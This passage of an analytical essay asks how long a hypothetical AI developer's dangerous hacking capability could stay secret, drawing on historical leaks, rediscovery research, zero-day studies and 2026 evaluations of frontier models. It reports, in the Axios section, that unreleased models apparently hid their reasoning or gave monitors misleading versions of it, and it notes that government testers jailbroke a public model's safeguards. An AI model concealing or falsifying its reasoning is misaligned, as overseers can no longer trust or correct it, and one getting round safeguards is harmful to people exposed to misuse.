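The American programme to build the atomic bomb shows even more clearly that people can leak a secret without making it public. According to the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed officials by preaching that the power of God was greater than the devastating energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

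Some disclosures about the Manhattan Project came close to the truth. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes a report that correctly named and located one of the project's secret cities, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and hinted that people there were making explosives. The public still did not learn about the bomb until the United States used it in August 1945.

Within days of Britain's 1941 decision to start research on an atomic bomb, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviet government about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Later, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed on weapons information from the Los Alamos laboratory. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a device similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Gibson (2025) credits the three spies with making this possible in *Betrayal,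 treason, lies, and spies*.

American officials didn't know how badly they had failed to keep the project secret. The project's internal history, written in 1944, stated that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this passage and notes that Soviet agents had penetrated the project. The FBI learned about Hall only in the early 1950s. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the government quietly dropped the matter because Hall admitted nothing and it would not reveal in court that it had been decoding Soviet messages. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) explains that historians did not confirm a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

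Grimes assumes that any leak ends a secret. It would be more accurate to treat p as the chance that a person discloses something, multiplied by the chance that the disclosure reaches the public and convinces it. At the Manhattan Project, the chance of disclosure was high, but the chance that a disclosure would reach and convince the public was tiny. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports few indications that Germany penetrated the project, so loose talk did not automatically help enemies either. The Soviet Union learned so much because it recruited informants and some scientists volunteered information.

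If Developer A's secret leaked in the same way, a foreign intelligence service might get the test results, or the model itself, while the people who run hospitals and power grids heard nothing. Those people would be worse off than if nothing had leaked, because they would face a second potential attacker and have no more warning than before.

### What AI employees have told reporters

Employees of AI companies do talk. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests,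 and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

The sources also described arguments inside the companies about whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

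This is hard to reconcile with Grimes's lowest value of p. Even if 10,000 people could have described these debates, which is a generous estimate, and 24 of them did so within a year, the rate would be 0.24% per person per year, almost 600 times his low value and about ten times his high one. At that rate, a leak within six months would be practically certain among 5,000 insiders, while the chance would be about 45% among 500 and only about 7% among Developer A's sixty employees.

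This is a rough estimate of how readily people talk, and it is probably too high for a closely held secret. Some of the sources were outside the companies. A reporter who already has ten sources can more easily persuade an eleventh, so the sources did not all decide independently to talk. The estimate also repeats Grimes's error of starting from something that became public. A company-wide argument about safety is also much easier to discuss than the results of a restricted project. OpenAI's information tenting rules are meant to hide such projects from most of its staff, and AI agents that take over testing and engineering could further reduce the number of people who need to know.

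The report also does not show how quickly these leaks happened. An outsider can't tell whether the secret lasted two weeks or most of a year without knowing when the companies first had the models and how long employees had been worried about them.

### The price of talking

A company can lower p with non-disclosure agreements, in which employees promise to keep its information confidential and may have to pay damages if they don't. The threat of damages can deter an employee from calling a reporter, but it does nothing to prevent accidents, such as the one that revealed Anthropic's Mythos model early. It may also do little to stop a spy, who expects never to be caught.

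Even without such an agreement, an employee might fear what happened to the people in Grimes's examples. Hagen recounts that Whitehurst lost his job after he took his complaints to the Department of Justice, and was vindicated ten years later. Thomas Drake, an employee of the National Security Agency, first told Congress about the agency's surveillance. When that had little effect, he went to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him.

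Whistleblower protection is meant to reduce these risks and so raise p. How much it would help in a case like Developer A's depends on what people can report and to whom. A rule that protects only people who report crimes may be useless to an employee whose company has a dangerous model but has broken no law. If the rule protects only reports to a regulator, an employee can safely tell the regulator about the model, but the owners of vulnerable networks will hear about it only if the regulator decides to warn them.

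People keep secrets out of loyalty and conviction as well as fear of penalties. The official history of the Manhattan Project attributes its security largely to patriotism, loyalty to the soldiers, and the belief that publicity would help the enemy. An AI researcher who fears helping attackers may likewise stay silent without a contract. But the same researcher might talk at once, whatever the penalty, if they discovered that the company planned to use the capability itself.

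### Talk and proof

An employee who does talk still has to convince people. Others revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance before Snowden did. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but Hagen says that little came of it. Drake and Bill Binney, another employee of the agency, did not have much more success. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded in 2013, seven years after Klein, because he had proof.

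Buxtun also tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* without result. If a secret only has to last six months, a delay like this may matter more than whether anybody talks.

A disclosure can reveal a secret and still get the details wrong. Winterbotham wrote about Bletchley Park from memory, and a review published by the CIA called his book "a prolific source of misinformation". Readers learned from it that Britain had broken important German codes, but they could not rely on its account of what the codebreakers had achieved in a particular battle.

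The Axios account has the same limitation. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models and that many employees were frightened of them. It did not include test results that would let a hospital work out whether its own network was at risk, or let another laboratory check how good the models were at breaking into networks. A leak that a powerful model exists may persuade a government to ask questions or a rival to work faster, but network owners need to know what the model can do, with enough evidence to justify the cost of preparing for it.

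An employee of Developer A could try to supply that evidence in several ways. Internal test results would be informative, but the company could call them fake or out of date. A list of previously unknown software flaws would be harder to dismiss because the software's makers could check each flaw themselves, though they would have to take the employee's word that a model had found them. A copy of the model's weights would be the most convincing evidence. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run the model and see what it did, but could also use it to break into networks.

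## Whether others will make the same discovery

Even if none of Developer A's sixty employees ever talks, a rival might train a model that can break into the same networks. The no-suppression argument's second premise is that rivals will make the same discovery. History mostly supports this, although rediscovery has taken anywhere from days to decades. But rediscovery by itself only ends Developer A's monopoly, and the capability stays secret from everyone else until one of those who found it reveals it.

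### Multiple discovery

Sociologists call a result that several people reach independently a "multiple". Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who submitted patent applications for the telephone almost simultaneously. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*. They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention are in place, it is inevitable and does not depend on any one inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

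The sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that multiples are the normal case, and that discoveries made by only one person need a special explanation. He pointed out that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly drawn attention to multiples (Merton 1963). He thought most single discoveries were "forestalled multiples", as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it. If Darwin had not published the theory of evolution, someone else would have, but after he published it nobody else could discover it independently. Scientists' anxiety about being first suggests that they also expect others to make the same discoveries.

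This explanation is hard to test because it can account for almost any discovery that was made only once. Secret discoveries provide a better test, since a result nobody has heard of cannot stop others from pursuing it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of Merton's examples, the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished at his death. Other people rediscovered them. In 1781, Cavendish found the relationship between voltage and current now known as Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in 1827. The world learned that Cavendish had been first only in 1879, when James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's papers. This case supports Merton's claim, but the rediscovery took 46 years.

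Critics often object that lists of multiple discoveries count loosely similar results as the same. Ogburn and Thomas noted that five men each had a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat. But Claude de Jouffroy's boat of 1783 and Robert Fulton's of 1807 were different machines, and only Fulton's led to a lasting commercial service. Several people invented the steamboat if the term means any boat that an engine can move, but far fewer did if it means a boat that could make money.

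A rival's AI model might be able to break into networks, as the secret one can, but use different flaws or succeed only against weaker defences. A hospital that hears about the rival's model still has a reason to strengthen its network, whichever model attacks it first. But if the rival's model is much weaker, the hospital may not strengthen its network enough to stop the secret one.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used a more systematic definition. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. Such papers do the same job, even if their contents differ. Li and colleagues found that breakthroughs do tend to be multiples, as Merton had argued. However, Merton had assumed that independent discoveries follow a Poisson distribution,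 as they would if every discovery had the same average number of finders. In the data, a few discoveries had far more finders than this predicts. A typical rate of rediscovery is therefore a poor guide to whether others will find any particular secret.

### How long rediscovery takes

Suppose that m rivals are looking for a capability and that each finds it at an average rate of λ per year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is:

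exp(−mλt)

If m rivals would each independently make the discovery at a rate of λ per year, the average wait for the first rediscovery is 1/(mλ) years. With four rivals and a rate of 0.5 each, the average wait is six months, compared with two years for a single rival. These numbers are illustrative, but the lags between real AI developers are often months too.

If only one finder in ten announces the capability, announcements come at a tenth of the rate, or 0.2 per year, and the public finds out after five years on average.

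The five-year figure assumes that a newcomer replaces each rival that finds the capability and stays silent, so that four rivals are always looking. If no one replaces them and each of the four decides only once whether to announce, there is a 66% chance that all four stay silent and the public never finds out this way. The table shows results for both assumptions.

| Time | No rival has found it | Still secret, silent finders replaced | Still secret, only four rivals |
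|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1 year | 14% | 82% | 85% |
| 2 years | 2% | 67% | 77% |
| 5 years | Almost 0% | 37% | 68% |

After two years, Developer A would almost certainly have lost its monopoly, but the capability would probably still be secret, so public silence is very weak evidence about who has it. With only four rivals and no announcement after two years, there would still be about a 98% chance that at least one rival had found the capability. If every developer that found it announced immediately, the same silence would prove that no rival had.

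### Shared methods and shared blind spots

The formula assumes that the rivals' chances are independent, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often buy the same chips. If the four rivals in the example always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one searcher, and the average wait would be two years instead of six months.

It also matters whether the rivals use the same methods as Developer A. If Developer A got its capability by doing what everyone else does, but on a slightly larger scale, its rivals will probably develop it too before long, perhaps all in the same few months. If it used an unusual training method that nobody else thinks is promising, four rivals may be hardly more likely than one to discover the capability.

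An outsider usually doesn't know which of these is true, and using the average λ gives a misleading answer. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. The average is still 0.5, but the chance that none of the four rivals has found the capability after two years is about 34%, not the 2% that a λ of 0.5 would give. Almost all of that 34% comes from the case where λ is 0.05. A capability that has stayed undiscovered for two years is probably hard for rivals to find, so it may well stay undiscovered for much longer.

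AI models that search for software flaws give direct evidence of shared blind spots. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, took 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had discovered and tested whether ten cheaper models could find them again. Each model searched four times. The best found 65 of the 95, and the worst found 38. In the runs where the models first prepared a briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed another 11. If the models had succeeded independently at the same rates, fewer than one flaw would be expected in each group.

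Most of the flaws that every model found were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 flaws that they all missed were in large C programs, where the evidence for a flaw is often spread across many parts of the code. The results may exaggerate how similar the models are, because all ten worked inside the same software and followed similar instructions. The researchers also told the models which files to examine, which made rediscovery much easier than if they had to search a whole program.

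Using different models helped a little. One search by each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by the best model alone. Even together, the forty searches with a briefing found only 84 of the 95 flaws.

### Public-key cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. Anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message, but only the person with the matching private key can read it.

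James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. GCHQ kept all three results classified.

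Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea in 1976, with a method of agreeing on a key that was essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the RSA system, which is very close to Cocks's method. The rediscoveries took six years for the general idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. Unlike the steamboats, the rediscoveries were mathematically nearly identical to the originals.

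GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until December 1997, when public-key cryptography had been in textbooks for about twenty years. The agency had kept secret for 27 years that it got there first. But it kept the possibility of public-key cryptography secret for only about six years, because the academics who rediscovered it wanted to publish.

This case supports the no-suppression argument as it applies to the capability itself. From 1976, anyone who needed to know that public-key cryptography existed could learn about it, whether or not GCHQ admitted anything. Similarly, if a rival of Developer A published a full account of a similar model, network owners could prepare without ever hearing of Developer A. But the rediscovery gave the public no reason to suspect that an intelligence agency had known about public-key cryptography for years, and the rival's account would not show what Developer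 A had already done with its model.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the second case, differential cryptanalysis, rediscovery did not make the capability public. The technique is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference affects the encrypted versions. With enough pairs, the patterns can reveal the key.

Researchers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, by 1974. They were then designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, and they made it resistant to the technique. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), they agreed not to explain their design choices, because doing so would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. According to the journalist Steven Levy, the NSA already knew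 about the technique when IBM found it.

If Levy is right, IBM's rediscovery ended the NSA's monopoly in 1974 at the latest. Two organisations now knew how to attack a wide range of ciphers, but the other people who designed and used those ciphers were no better prepared than before. In 1987, for example, researchers at the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very vulnerable to the attack.

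The secret ended when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel outside this arrangement, found the technique. They published it in 1990, sixteen years after IBM had it. They noticed that DES resisted the attack unusually well, which made some people suspect that its designers had known about it. Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, confirmed in 1994 that they had.

The two cases differ mainly in who made the rediscovery. Diffie and Hellman were academics with strong reasons to publish, while IBM was cooperating with the agency that wanted the technique kept secret. Counting the organisations that could make a discovery is therefore only a first step towards estimating how long it will stay secret, because a single researcher who wants to publish can be enough to make it public.

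Like Grimes's examples, both secrets came to light, so they can't show how common such long secrets are. Both also involved mathematics that a few people could work out with little equipment.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Secret software flaws are the closest we have to a large set of measured cases. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet released a fix for. Governments and criminals collect zero-days to break into computers, and a zero-day loses much of its value once somebody else finds and reports it.

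*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied 207 zero-day exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of undisclosed software flaws. A private research group had collected them between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris reported much higher figures in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined 2,679 flaws in four pieces of software, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them.

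| Flaws | Number | Found again | Within about three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart's private collection | 207 | 5.8% a year | 0.9% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | not given |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | not given |

The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart asked how often outsiders made public the flaws that skilled researchers had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues asked how often, after someone had reported a flaw to the software's maker, somebody else reported the same one before a fix came out. The researchers who kept flaws secret probably looked for different flaws and used different techniques from people who report flaws for a reward. Easy flaws also get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the most severe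 flaws in its programmes were reported more than once, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

The gap is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw in the collection survived for an average of 6.9 years before outsiders disclosed it. Their model assumes a constant rate of disclosure, so this lifetime implies that about 13.5% of the flaws become public in a year. That is more than twice their own figure of 5.76%, and close to the 12.7% in the other study. The two rates differ partly because the lifetime estimate covers only 127 exploits and leaves out, for instance, flaws that programmers removed by accident when they rewrote the code. The lower figure is also a median, so a few years with high disclosure rates have little effect on it.

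Both studies probably underestimate how often different people find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only if that person reported the flaw before a fix came out, and people have little reason to report a flaw after that. The records are also incomplete. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so it did not count as a rediscovery. Some errors inflate the estimates instead, since researchers who follow each other's work may look in the same place, and their finds are then not independent.

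A more serious gap is that Ablon and Bogart's figures leave out groups that find a flaw and keep it secret. In a critique of their RAND Corporation report, the blogger hboeck objects that nobody could calculate the true rate of rediscovery without access to every zero-day that every group had found. If an intelligence agency had quietly found half the flaws in the report's collection, the figures would be the same. They therefore measure how often a secret flaw becomes public, but can't show how often another group has found it.

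In the first version of their paper, in July 2017, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this estimate in October because outsiders don't know what kinds of flaws the government holds.

### Flaws that AI finds

AI has made duplicate discoveries much more common. Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a developer who sees the security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Tarreau wrote that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. He said the team also received duplicate reports every day, in which two people using similar tools had found the same flaw, and that this had never happened before.

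Other developers described the same change in a mailing-list discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, a program for sharing files between computers, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws had more than one report. This is well over twice the overall rate Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's rough guess about one project.

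Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained about "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the Linux kernel's new documentation, several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day. Shared methods have made these discoveries less independent but much faster.

Software developers have traditionally assumed that flaws are rarely rediscovered. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows about 90 days for a fix, which is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to the belief that discoveries are scarce, and still cites the 5.7% rediscovery estimate from 2017. No newer study has measured the rate for flaws that someone is keeping secret.

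This rate may have risen. Lbath and colleagues found that from July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. The finding covers only software whose flaws have a known age, and few records name the tool that found them, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain. But an agency could have been holding flaws this old for years. If secret flaws now became public six times as fast as in Ablon and Bogart's collection, their average life would fall from 6.9 years to about 14 months.

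The kernel's developers have responded by giving up some secrecy. Their documentation now requires people to publicly report flaws found with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...* They reason that if one person can find a flaw with a common tool, others probably already have. Some of them may be criminals or intelligence agencies, who don't send reports and so don't appear among the duplicates.

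Rediscovering a software flaw is a much narrower discovery than rediscovering a capability. If Developer A's model had found a hundred secret flaws, other people's AI tools might find and report most of them within a year or two, and the software's makers could fix them. The model would then lose many of its ways into networks without anyone learning that it existed. It could also look for new flaws, which network owners would have no special reason to expect because they still would not know about the model.

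## How quickly rival AI developers match a new capability

A rival could end Developer A's monopoly with a model that was about as good at breaking into networks, even if it found none of the same software flaws. AI developers have often matched each other in this broader sense, usually within months. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking skill. Anthropic has published the date its staff started using the model, and a British government institute later gave the same tests to Mythos Preview and a rival's model.

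### From internal use to a rival's match

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's system card. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

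Outsiders learned about the model by accident a month later. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. The software behind the company's blog made files public unless someone changed a setting. Two security researchers, one at LayerX Security and one at the University of Cambridge, had separately found the files, which included a draft announcement describing the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

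On 7 April Anthropic officially announced the model and offered it to more than 40 organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models with similar powers in 6 to 18 months. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported this forecast, but also quoted a source saying that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model.

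The source was right. On 30 April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* pointed out that the results cast doubt on Graham's forecast after only three weeks.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days until AISI's GPT-5.5 results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 24 February | 65 |
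| Fortune reports the exposed drafts | 26 March | 35 |
| Anthropic gives the model to selected organisations | 7 April | 23 |

OpenAI almost certainly developed GPT-5.5 in parallel with Mythos Preview, not in response to it, because 35 days is too short to plan, train and test such a model. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before AISI published its results, so its real delay was shorter than 65 days. It might even have reached this capability first. In February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model trained directly to find software flaws and the first it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity.

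Even if Anthropic had told nobody about Mythos Preview, network owners would probably have learned from OpenAI's model that AI models could hack this well, about two months after Anthropic's staff did. This is the strongest evidence from AI for the premise that rivals will find the same thing, because the match did not depend on Anthropic's announcement. Graham's forecast is also a warning to anyone who hopes to keep such a secret, because he knew Anthropic's model well but could not see how far OpenAI had got.

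### How similar the two models were

AISI first gave the models 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, and the harder ones included figuring out how a program works without its source code, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malicious software. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, managed 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

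The 2.8-point gap between the two leading models was within the margin of error. Earlier that month, AISI had given Mythos Preview a score of 73% on expert tasks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which differs from the model's later score by more than 2.8 points.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". The model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps, such as stealing login details and moving from one computer to another, to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the whole attack, but Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

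Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. If both had a one-in-four chance of success, their totals would still differ in about 79% of such comparisons. Average progress is more informative, and both models averaged around 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model when AISI first tested Mythos Preview, had averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders or security monitoring, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so similar scores don't prove that the two models would do equally well against a carefully guarded bank.

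Mythos Preview soon regained the lead when AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 now had 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both the earlier version and GPT-5.5 had failed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered these results on 14 May, two weeks after GPT-5.5 had drawn level.

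The lead on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests that Anthropic had moved ahead again, even though it had not launched a new model. An outsider who tracks only model releases would miss an improvement like this, and a developer that wanted to hide one would not have to explain a launch.

By matching the capability, OpenAI also made it more widely available, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale to the public. The public version had safeguards against misuse, but AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got around them for every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

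### Whether smaller models could already do it

Some people argued that Mythos Preview was never far ahead. Ten days after its release, Bruce Schneier and David Lie reported in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. If so, part of the capability was already available to the public before anyone announced it.

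The claim is weaker than it may sound, because Anthropic had already published the examples, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know where to look. A model can also score well on known flaws by reporting too many flaws overall. Schneier and Lie mention research on similar models, which found that the ones that detect nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent flaws in already corrected code. They also criticise Anthropic for publishing its successes without saying how often Mythos Preview was wrong.

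Finding a flaw is also easier than turning it into an attack. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. Schneier and Lie do not report that any small model came close. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed to an analysis of another small model that did just as well but needed more "scaffolding" (instructions and supporting software) from its user. A skilled attacker could provide this, but a less skilled one would need a model that can do more of the work itself. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were new in that respect.

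### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In an earlier case, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had hidden the project from most of its own staff under the codename Strawberry. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with open weights four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. The newsletter Interconnects notes that DeepSeek moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies.

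R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary on *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But it did not match o1 on every test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 fell short of o1 on the WeirdML benchmark, a standard set of tests, as did an improved version in May 2025. Eleven months after o1 appeared, no open-weight model had caught up with it on these tests. DeepSeek therefore took four months to show that it could build a reasoning model, and much longer to build one as strong as o1 in all respects.

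### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best private models and open-weight ones is the most regularly measured evidence of how fast rivals catch up. It is also a rough guide to how long defenders have before a capability reaches everyone. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, using an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. He counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.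 After a release, the lag grows by a day each day until a higher-scoring open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, so the lag was then 93 days. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

The lag is longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measured the lag with a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only this field. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

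Others have found similar gaps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, matches the best open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well, and compares their release dates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research firm Lyptus. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measures how long open-weight models needed to catch up for each day of the period, and averages the results. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

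| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | 7 months |
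| Lyptus | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The shortest lags may understate how far open-weight models trail the leaders. Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, which would explain why the gap is about four months larger on private tests. A model can also come close to the leaders in general and still be poor at hacking, which is the relevant skill for a secret like Developer A's. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, scored near the best American models on popular tests, but the British institute found it far behind them on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

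Models improve a great deal during a lag of six or seven months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model six to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks only about 35% to 40% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, and AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat their jump.

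By late October, less than seven months after the release of Mythos Preview, there were signs that open-weight models were getting closer to its capability. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. But the task was easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is.

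### Why rivals catch up so fast

Rivals catch up quickly for several reasons, but some of them would not apply to a secret.

The most important reason rivals catch up quickly is probably that developers use similar methods. AISI believes that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Every frontier developer is pursuing these improvements for commercial reasons, so a company can end up with a model that hacks well without setting out to build one. The leading developers' models are also similarly capable. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

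Developers also publish much of what they learn. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run its models efficiently. A company that wants to follow Moonshot can start from these materials. Interconnects attributes the model's success to good work in well-known areas, such as data, algorithms and training environments.

Employees who move to a rival may not be able to bring code or documents, but they remember which approaches worked and, just as usefully, which ones wasted months. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has considered talent as one way for Chinese and open-weight developers to keep up. There are no good figures on how much time a rival saves by hiring these employees. At Developer A, only the sixty employees who know the secret could take it to a rival.

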